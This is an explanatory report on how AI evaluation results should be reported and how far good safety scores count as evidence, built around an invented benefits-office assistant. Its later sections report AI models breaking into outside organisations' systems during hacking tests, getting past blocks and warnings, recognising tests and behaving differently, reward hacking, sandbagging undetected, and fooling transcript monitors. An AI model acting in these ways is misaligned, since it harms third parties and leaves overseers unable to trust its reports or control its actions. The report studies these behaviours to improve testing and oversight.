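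In a post that applies to any kind of evaluation, ISED asks evaluators to state at least the purpose and context of the test, the method, the system's version and settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. ISED expects evaluators to use templates more and gives one from CAISI as an example.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a more specialised standard for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and provide a three-page template. Their checklist covers the threat, the test and its scoring, the methods used to get the model's best performance, the results, a comparison with human performance, and the interpretation.

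*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances of an evaluation: who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had to the system, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Access matters because evaluators who could only send messages to a finished product may miss problems they would have found with its filters switched off.

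Kaur's template is for red-team tests that found no failures. It has 22 fields, which the developer fills in once for each kind of harm and each model.

| Proposal | Type of evaluation | Something the others mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft | Automated benchmarks | Results for each item, and possibly transcripts |
| ISED | Any | Different levels of detail for different audiences |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Results that would have changed the conclusion |
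| Audit Cards | Audits of AI models | How the evaluators were chosen and paid |
| Kaur's template | Red-team tests with no failures | How often the test catches a model known to be unsafe |

### The shared core and the gaps

Together, the proposals cover eight core items: the purpose, the system's version and settings, the test items, the judge, the counts, the uncertainty, the limits and any conflicts of interest. No single proposal covers all eight well. Kaur's template requires the exact numbers of failures and trials, but it has no field for the judge, the system's settings or who ran the test. STREAM's checklist covers which model graded the answers, whether anyone modified it and whether its verdicts were compared with people's, but not who paid for the evaluation. Audit Cards cover payment but leave most technical details to other guides.

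Evaluators rarely report how they were chosen and paid. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published reports from 0 to 2 on each feature, and this one had the lowest average, 0.15.

ISED asks for the languages of the test items, the types of question, the date they were written, and any answers that change over time, such as who is Prime Minister of Canada. For the benefits office, the appeal deadline is such an answer. The International Network adds that evaluators who adjust prompts or scoring rules during a test should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators stopped adjusting because the test was fair or because the score was good.

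STREAM's most useful addition is to ask which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It also asks whether the developer set those conditions in advance, how long people had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. The benefits office, for example, could decide before testing to take the assistant offline if the guidance supports fewer than 85% of the assistant's claims. If the office chose the threshold after seeing the results, it could pick one that the assistant passes.

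Audit Cards include an expiry condition, which lists the changes that would make the results out of date. Staufer and colleagues mention further training of the model, new system components and a new context of use. For the office, the list would include any change to the model, the system prompt, the filter or the guidance.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a newer NIST draft, offers templates that the agency plans to submit as the basis for an international standard. The templates cover datasets and models but not whole systems, because Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation practices for systems less mature. They define a model as its architecture and parameters, so the templates exclude even a filter on the model's output. The office could use them to record which model it rents, but would have to write its own description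 of the assistant that claimants use.

### What to withhold, and from whom

The proposals accept that some details should stay private, but they differ on how to handle them. ISED sorts information by audience. The public gets enough to understand and assess the results, governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. If evaluators withhold the test items, ISED still wants them to explain how they created and checked them, perhaps with invented examples.

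ISED also recommends keeping part of a benchmark private even if the rest is public. A model that does much better on the public part may have trained on it. The private part needs to be large, because a developer can use the public questions to generate similar training data.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. That statement gives readers better evidence than the developer's word alone. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting such details, which at least shows readers that something is missing, but they don't say who should receive the full version.

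The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as necessary for evaluating the safety of AI agents, because a final score can fail to show what went wrong during a task. In transcripts from a customer service benchmark, the most common violations they found were incorrect charges and refunds, which accuracy scores would not have revealed.

Transcripts from the benefits office may contain claimants' personal data, and transcripts of red-team tests contain the prompts. The office could publish the number of prompts in each category, with one invented example for each category, and give the prompts and responses to another public body. That body could confirm in the report that the counts match the records.

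### What the law requires

Some laws require developers to publish information about their evaluations. Others only require them to inform customers or regulators, or to keep records, which a company can do without making any results public. The table summarises the main duties.

| Law or code | To publish | To inform others or keep records |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Instructions for use, in an EU database with some exceptions | Accuracy figures for deployers; test reports kept for authorities |
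| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full model report, sent to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Unredacted versions kept for five years; serious safety incidents reported to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's safety framework | Safety incidents reported to the state within 72 hours |

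The EU AI Act (2024) is the most relevant to the office's three results. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the guidance may fall outside that category, but one that assesses a claimant's eligibility is much more likely to be covered, so an office in the EU would need legal advice.

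Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it will be used. The provider must also prepare technical documentation that explains why its metrics are suitable and includes dated, signed test reports. It must keep this documentation for ten years in case the authorities ask for it, but has no general duty to publish it.

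The Act doesn't prescribe a metric for a benefits assistant or require a confidence interval. A provider could therefore argue that "faithfulness 0.94" meets the duty to declare a level of accuracy, although the office would learn little from that figure about whether to rely on the assistant.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them to listed uses such as benefits from August 2026, but it amended the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

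The Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires model evaluations and adversarial testing, and *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) calls for public reports to include the resulting evidence. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the testers set out to measure rather than a flaw in the test. The AI Office receives this evidence, but the public may see only a summary.

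Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to disclose in it how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions. Staufer and colleagues propose a similar approach. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

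The two state laws are aimed at harms such as mass deaths or enormous financial losses. They wouldn't require anyone to report how often a benefits assistant gives the wrong deadline. To learn most of what it needs to know, the office would do better to write reporting requirements into its contract with the developer.

### The assistant's three results, rewritten

Suppose the office retests the assistant and writes its own report. The report would begin with the facts that apply to all three results:

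- **Purpose:** The office ran these tests to decide whether to keep the assistant on its website.
- **System:** The office tested version 3.2 of the assistant, with its filter on and the guidance of 1 June 2026. An appendix lists the model, system prompt, temperature and search settings.
- **Interests:** The developer wrote the red-team prompts and would lose its contract if the office withdrew the assistant.
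- **Withheld material:** The office has not published the prompts. Another public agency compared the counts with the full records and found that they matched.
- **Expiry:** The results do not cover any later version of the assistant or its guidance.

The three results follow, each under the line from the original documentation that it replaces. The numbers are invented, like the office.

| Original line | "Faithfulness 0.94" |
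|---|---|
| Definition | Share of claims in the assistant's answers that the retrieved guidance supports, according to caseworkers |
| Counts | 447 of 500 claims (89%), chosen at random from 300 answers. The assistant declined another 30 questions, and the guidance covers 12 of those |
| 95% interval | 86% to 93% |
| Judge error | The automated judge that gave 0.94 accepted 438 of the 447 supported claims (98%) and 32 of the 53 unsupported ones (60%) |
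| Configuration and date | Version 3.2, on questions from May's chat logs; tested 8–12 June 2026 |
| What it supports | The retrieved guidance supports about nine in ten of the claims that the assistant makes. |
| What it doesn't support | The result does not show that the claims are true, because the guidance may be out of date. |

The headline figure falls from 94% to 89% because the office now uses the caseworkers' verdicts instead of the lenient automated judge's. The interval accounts for the correlation between claims in the same answer, and the questions the assistant declined appear separately.

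| Original line | "Largest gap between language groups 6 points" |
|---|---|
| Definition | Difference between English and Polish in the share of answers that caseworkers marked as correct |
| Counts | English: 460 of 500 (92%). Polish: 43 of 50 (86%). The office tested no other languages |
| 95% interval | From 2 points in favour of Polish to 18 points in favour of English |
| Judge error | A second caseworker rechecked 100 English answers and all 50 Polish ones, and agreed with the first on 96 and 47 |
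| Configuration and date | Version 3.2, on questions from May's chat logs; tested 15–19 June 2026 |
| What it supports | The assistant answered most of the sampled questions correctly in both languages. |
| What it doesn't support | The result does not show whether the assistant serves Polish speakers worse than English speakers, or how well it serves anyone else. |

Only one gap had been measured, so calling it the "largest" in the original line suggested that someone had compared several languages and found smaller gaps in the others. Dhar and colleagues ask developers to list the languages they tested because a claim that a model supports a language doesn't mean that anyone has evaluated it in that language. The next step is to test more questions in Polish and start testing the other languages that claimants use.

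| Original line | "0 failures on 300 red-team prompts" |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of hostile prompts for which the assistant helps with a false claim or discloses another person's data, with one attempt per prompt |
| Counts | 0 of 300 prompts, ten from each of 30 templates. A copy without the filter and safety instructions failed on 40 of them. The real assistant refused 6 of 200 honest questions on similar subjects |
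| One-sided 95% upper bound | 1.0% if the prompts are independent and the judge misses nothing; about 1.8% after allowing for related prompts and missed failures |
| Judge error | The automated judge flagged 80 of 100 answers that caseworkers knew to be harmful |
| Configuration and date | Version 3.2; tested 22 June 2026 |
| What it supports | A failure rate above about 2% is unlikely for single attempts at requests like these. |
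| What it doesn't support | The result does not rule out rarer failures, failures after repeated attempts, or harms outside the definition, such as wrong deadlines. |

The upper bound needed the most work because Kaur's template requires an estimate of how strongly the trials are correlated, and a run with no failures can't show whether failures tend to occur together. The office estimated the correlation from the weakened copy's 40 failures. Suppose it was 0.1 for prompts that share a template. The correlation might be different for the real assistant, but 0.1 is a better guess than zero.

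The template's formula for the effective sample size is also inconsistent with the one Kaur uses elsewhere in the paper. It uses the number of responses per prompt instead of the number of related prompts in a cluster. With one response per prompt, the template's formula gives 300 independent trials, whereas the other gives about 158 with ten prompts per cluster.

Putting 158 into the usual formula for zero failures would give an upper bound of 1.9%. Kaur warns against this because the formula requires an actual count of independent trials. She recommends a model that represents the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which the failure rate varies from one template to another. For the office's test, this model gives an upper bound of 1.4%. The judge catches 80% of failures, so we divide by 0.8 to get the 1.8% in the table.

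Kaur also asks developers to state the strongest claim that their sample size supports. If the prompts were independent and the judge perfect, 300 prompts would be just enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. It would take 458 to multiply the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by ten. Since the office's prompts are related and its judge misses some failures, even the claim that the failure rate is below 1% is slightly too strong.

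### Will anyone read it?

The director might reasonably object that three short lines have become three tables. But the lines themselves can be nearly as short as before:

- "The guidance supports 89% of the assistant's claims (86% to 93%)."
- "Correct answers: English 92%, Polish 86%, with too few Polish questions to tell whether the gap is real."
- "0 failures on 300 single attempts, so the failure rate could still be almost 2%."

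These lines could go on the website, with the tables one click away and the settings in an appendix. A claimant can read the first line, the director can read the tables before deciding whether to keep the assistant, and another benefits office can use the appendix to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues built an evaluation database that likewise presents the same results differently to researchers and policy staff. Dhar and colleagues add that a report should be easy to find wherever people access the model, such as in the developer's instructions for connecting to it.

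A long report also takes time to write. Reuel and colleagues reduce the work by letting evaluators leave some fields blank and filling in others automatically from existing records. Automatic filling works well for settings such as the temperature, which testing software can record, but less well for statements about what a result supports, because someone has to think about them.

McCaslin and colleagues think a common standard would save time, since developers often write model reports under commercial pressure and have to decide from scratch what is essential. Amironesei and Dunietz heard something similar from companies, but acknowledge that more informative documents can be harder to understand and keep up to date. The office can limit the work by choosing which results get a full entry. ISED wants the level of detail to match the system's risk, so a report on a tool that suggests opening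 hours wouldn't need a correlation estimate.

The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming and limit innovation. STREAM and Audit Cards assess how well a report describes an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was good. Audit Cards gives a report full marks for the item on review if it discloses that nobody reviewed the work and explains why. This is a sensible way to measure transparency, but a developer could advertise a high score for a useless test that was well documented.

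The fields that do most to prevent this are those where an honest answer can embarrass the developer. A developer can fill in "temperature 0.3" without thinking, but a weak test is harder to hide when the report has to include the weakened copy's failures or a threshold set in advance.

Outside criticism also helps. Dhar and colleagues want each report to name a team that handles challenges, with published deadlines for its responses and decisions. They expect confirmed problems to lead to corrections or further testing. Under this proposal, the office would have to answer a claimants' association that objected to its definition of failure.

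No template can reveal a test that a company leaves out of its report. For example, McCaslin and colleagues say the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Some other fields address this problem by registering studies in advance, and Kaur wants developers to register the harms they will test, how they will sample and how they will decide. The office could publish a list of its planned tests each year, so that anyone could ask about a test that never appeared in a report.

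## How far do good scores count as evidence of safety?

Suppose the benefits office tests its assistant again next year and every result is good. The guidance supports nearly all of the assistant's claims, caseworkers find no gap between languages, and the assistant passes every red-team prompt. The director would like to conclude that the assistant is safe to keep on the website. That conclusion needs four premises as well as the scores:

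- The tests measured the harms that matter.
- The assistant behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
- The developer did not train or tune the assistant towards these particular tests.
- The remaining failure rate is tolerable, given how serious the failures are.

If any of these assumptions is false, the assistant can be unsafe even when every score is accurate. The best recent evidence on them comes from models that can write and run code for hours, which can do damage in many more ways than a benefits assistant can.

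### Harms that nobody tested for

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to find information hidden on a fictional company's computer. The prompt stated the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left a connection open. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, and Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The models ran without the misuse safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products.

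Anthropic had tested for this general kind of behaviour. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, it reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model seemed aware it was overstepping. Anthropic still rated the model roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in its alignment tests and considered the risk from misaligned behaviour very low. A careful reader of the card would have expected Mythos 5 to overstep occasionally, but not to attack strangers' computers.

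In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. It has since built a simulated exercise of this kind. The table shows how often five models took at least one severely harmful action in it, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

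| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had looked about equally well aligned in the June tests, but Mythos 5 did serious harm twice as often in this one. Monitoring of ordinary use hadn't distinguished Mythos 5 from the better-behaved models either. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get around restrictions, or to access services illegitimately, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses Anthropic checked. Mythos 5 had done so about as often. An average over everyday work is weak evidence of how a model behaves in situations that rarely come up in that work.

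The 82% comes from a simulation run by an automated auditor that was trying to provoke misbehaviour. It isn't a forecast for real use, where Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear limits come up.

The incidents also show that a test can produce evidence of a harm that nobody counts. They took place during the kind of hacking test that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. Such a test measures whether the model captures the hidden information, regardless of whose computers it attacks along the way. Nobody noticed the break-ins until Anthropic searched the transcripts in July, and that search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. The office's faithfulness score can also miss a harm. If the search function retrieved a letter by mistake and the assistant quoted another claimant's address from it, the metric would count the address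 as a supported claim.

To check coverage, the office should first list the harms, with help from caseworkers and claimants, and only then check which harms have a test. The tests should include requests that the assistant can't properly fulfil. For example, a claimant without a tenancy agreement may ask how to complete a form that requires one. An assistant tested only on answerable questions might suggest something close to forgery.

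### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that it is in a test. The table gives the rates from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Some come from OpenAI's replays of its staff's coding tasks, and others come from Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage.

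| Setting | Model | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding sessions | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed coding sessions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding sessions | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

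Replays of real work are evidently harder to recognise as tests than purpose-built tests are, but in both settings, comments that the task might be a test were more common from Astra than from the earlier models.

A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better results than GPT-5.6 Sol's, OpenAI excluded every coding task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of it. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer over all the tasks. This suggests that the awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't explain Astra's better results. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, as Anthropic found Mythos 5 sometimes did. When Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representation of being graded, the way it communicated in coding tasks changed. This experiment is more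 informative than reading the reasoning because it shows what happens when the suspected cause is changed.

Two tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised limits gave very different results. In the first, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

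A reader who saw only the first test might have concluded that Astra stays within its limits. When OpenAI revised the card on 9 September, it warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and noted that the shortcut test covers only two planted services during unusually hard exercises.

Astra may have looked worse in the AISI test because it suspected that it was being tested. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes because it had spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 60 runs are weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI is running further experiments to check this.

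The Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to rely on the model's judgement here. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models wrote that everything was simulated. It now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

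More tests of the same kind can't rule out an unsafe assistant that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose the director thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant is safe, a 30% chance that it is unsafe and has a 90% chance of failing each test suite, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but recognises tests and behaves well during them. One clean suite raises the chance that it is safe to 82%. Ten clean suites raise it to only 86%, and a hundred would leave it at 86%, because an assistant that recognises the tests passes them all.

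Kaur uses information theory to make the general point. If a model infers that it is being tested and settles on one way of behaving, every later result reflects that single decision, so all the results together can't carry more information than the decision does. The office would learn more from a few tests that the assistant can't distinguish from a claimant's message, written with the same kinds of spelling mistakes and sent through the same web form.

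### Training towards the test

Developers can raise a score without improving the property behind it. The clearest way is contamination. OpenAI suspects this is part of the reason GPT-6 Sol scored much higher on the public version of ExploitBench than on the internal one. A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a known test. This isn't necessarily bad if the improvement carries over to situations the model hasn't practised. For example, a model that practises refusing to help with fraud may get better at refusing fraud requests in general.

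Anthropic tested whether training against what it calls biased reasoning carries over to new scenarios. In biased reasoning, a model explains away evidence that gets in the way of its goal. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it on a broader set of alignment tasks, such as impossible assignments where the right response was to give up. It then compared this version with the final Mythos 5 on 12 scenarios kept out of training, scored from 1 (best) to 10. The average score was about 5.2 before the two versions split, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version with more alignment tasks. The training did carry over, at least to other simulated scenarios.

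Training on flawed tasks can also affect how a model behaves in other settings. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended. It then tested this variant and eight production models in a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the production models in none. Learning to satisfy a scoring program may therefore make a model more dangerous in settings without one.

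Milder forms of this occur in normal training. Anthropic's classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes for mild biased reasoning, depending on the stage. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check something. The rate didn't rise over the course of training, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded the habit.

One remedy is to write new tests after training has finished, as OpenAI did for two of its tests of Astra. In one, a second model blocks a command, and Astra never tried to get around the block. In the other, the model runs into a warning or a denied request, which Astra tried to get past in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can't have been trained on either test, so these results are better evidence of safety than its gains on prompts that earlier models had failed on.

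A test like this loses some of its value once developers know about it. Anthropic has made its new hacking simulation a standard part of pre-release testing and is also adding more impossible tasks to training. Both steps are sensible, but if the next model rarely misbehaves in the simulation, this may be partly because it was trained on similar tasks. Anthropic will need other scenarios to find out how the model handles unfamiliar tasks.

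Deployers can overfit to a test without training anything. Suppose the office tries five system prompts, each on its own set of 100 questions, and keeps the one with the highest score. If all five have a true accuracy of 90%, the highest score will average between 93% and 94%, because the office has selected the luckiest result. It should test the winning prompt again on fresh questions and publish only the second score.

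### How many failures are tolerable

Six of the runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. That would be an excellent failure rate for most published metrics, and a random sample of 300 runs would have had only about a 1% chance of including any of the six. Yet those six runs affected three organisations that had no part in the tests. The rate was probably low because few runs combined an open connection with a task the model couldn't complete, rather than because the models were careful.

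Suppose 5,000 people ask the office's assistant about opening hours each month and 5,000 ask about appeals. It gives 2% of the first group the wrong hours, so 100 people each waste a £5 bus fare. It gives 0.1% of the second group the wrong deadline, so five people each lose an appeal worth £4,000. Wrong hours are 20 times as common, but they cost claimants £500 a month, while wrong deadlines cost them £20,000. An update that halved the number of wrong hours and doubled the number of wrong deadlines would improve the assistant's accuracy but leave claimants much worse off.

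Safety scores are easier to judge when they are broken down by type of failure. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and tempting mistakes. With OpenAI's default rules about when to ask the user for approval, 3.0% of runs overall had a harmful outcome. The rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions, 4.5% for data leaks and 0.0% for destructive actions. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult. But a company whose agent has no access to payments could disregard the rate for unauthorised transactions and concentrate on the rate for data leaks.

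No test can determine how many lost appeals are acceptable. That depends on what claimants would do without the assistant, whether the office can reverse the damage, and who bears it. Claimants should have a say in the limit the office sets.

### What good scores do support

Good scores still provide some evidence of safety. Kaur compares AI testing to the early days of drug approval, when regulators treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators continued to use trials but required them to be large enough to support the claims that companies wanted to make. They also learned that an indirect measure, such as a blood test, is good evidence about survival only if it predicts survival in the patients concerned.

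Modest claims depend on fewer of the four premises. To show that an update hasn't brought back last month's faults, the office needs tests for those faults but not for every possible harm. OpenAI, for example, reruns old jailbreaks to check that Astra still resists them. Scores can also show that a model has got worse in one area while improving overall. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but more often for searching for login credentials.

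A failure can be informative even when a pass isn't. Kaur shows that if a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can cause the harm by 100, however rare the harm is. For example, OpenAI can look for the cause of the 60 attacks in the AISI simulation even though nobody knows how often Astra would do the same in real use.

Clean results are evidence against common harms. If a system passes a few hundred prompts that resemble real requests, with no failures, its failure rate on such requests is unlikely to be above about 1%. Many of the problems claimants meet, such as unsupported advice or poor answers in one language, are common enough for the office to measure well.

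### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with the overall claim and breaks it down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. Scores are only one kind of evidence, alongside safeguards, monitoring and facts about the design. The office's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
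|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't disclose claimants' records | It has no access to them, and engineers have checked its permissions | Someone connects it to the records database |
| Wrong deadlines rarely cost anyone an appeal | An ordinary program displays the deadline beside each answer, and caseworkers check a monthly sample | The rules change and nobody updates the program |
| Help with fraud rarely leads to a false payment | 0 failures on 300 prompts, and caseworkers check every claim before payment | The office starts paying some claims automatically |

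The red-team score supports only one claim, and that claim doesn't depend on the score alone. Even if the true failure rate were 1%, the caseworkers could still catch a harmful answer before it led to a false payment.

In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore assumes that Opus 5 could, and relies on protections including real-time filters on requests, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. It concludes that the risk is low but not negligible. This argument is more robust than one based on a good score, because it still holds if the model is more capable than the tests suggested.

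The weakness of relying on layers of protection is that they may fail together. Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Filter on risky actions by coding agents | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked |
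| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged, so probably missed | Caught | About 50% of actions flagged |

The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The same mistaken argument had caused both the model's own caution and the monitor to fail. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about software safeguards applies here too, since multiplying the failure rates of two layers that share a weakness doesn't give the chance that both fail.

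Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution because, as OpenAI explains, a monitor may need it to tell whether a model did badly on purpose or couldn't do the task. Astra's reasoning is also becoming less useful for this, because it reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to underperform without getting caught. Its scores on alignment tests improved while one of the main ways of checking them got weaker, so a safety case that cites the scores has to account for both.

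It is also unclear how to combine a test result with monitoring, safeguards and expert judgement. Kaur calculates how much a single result should change someone's mind, but leaves this question open. Developers currently state their overall assessment in words. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. It raised the assessment even though Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in the new simulations. Revising a judgement in this way is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check whether "low" is the right word.

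The developer usually also writes the argument that a system is safe, and has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Developers sometimes publish evidence against themselves. For example, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. But readers still have to trust that the developer found the errors that matter.

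Outside investigators can help if they have enough access. For the Claude incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period in question and to let its employees share confidential information. The benefits office could ask another public agency to run a smaller investigation and try to find a harm that the office's safety case doesn't mention.
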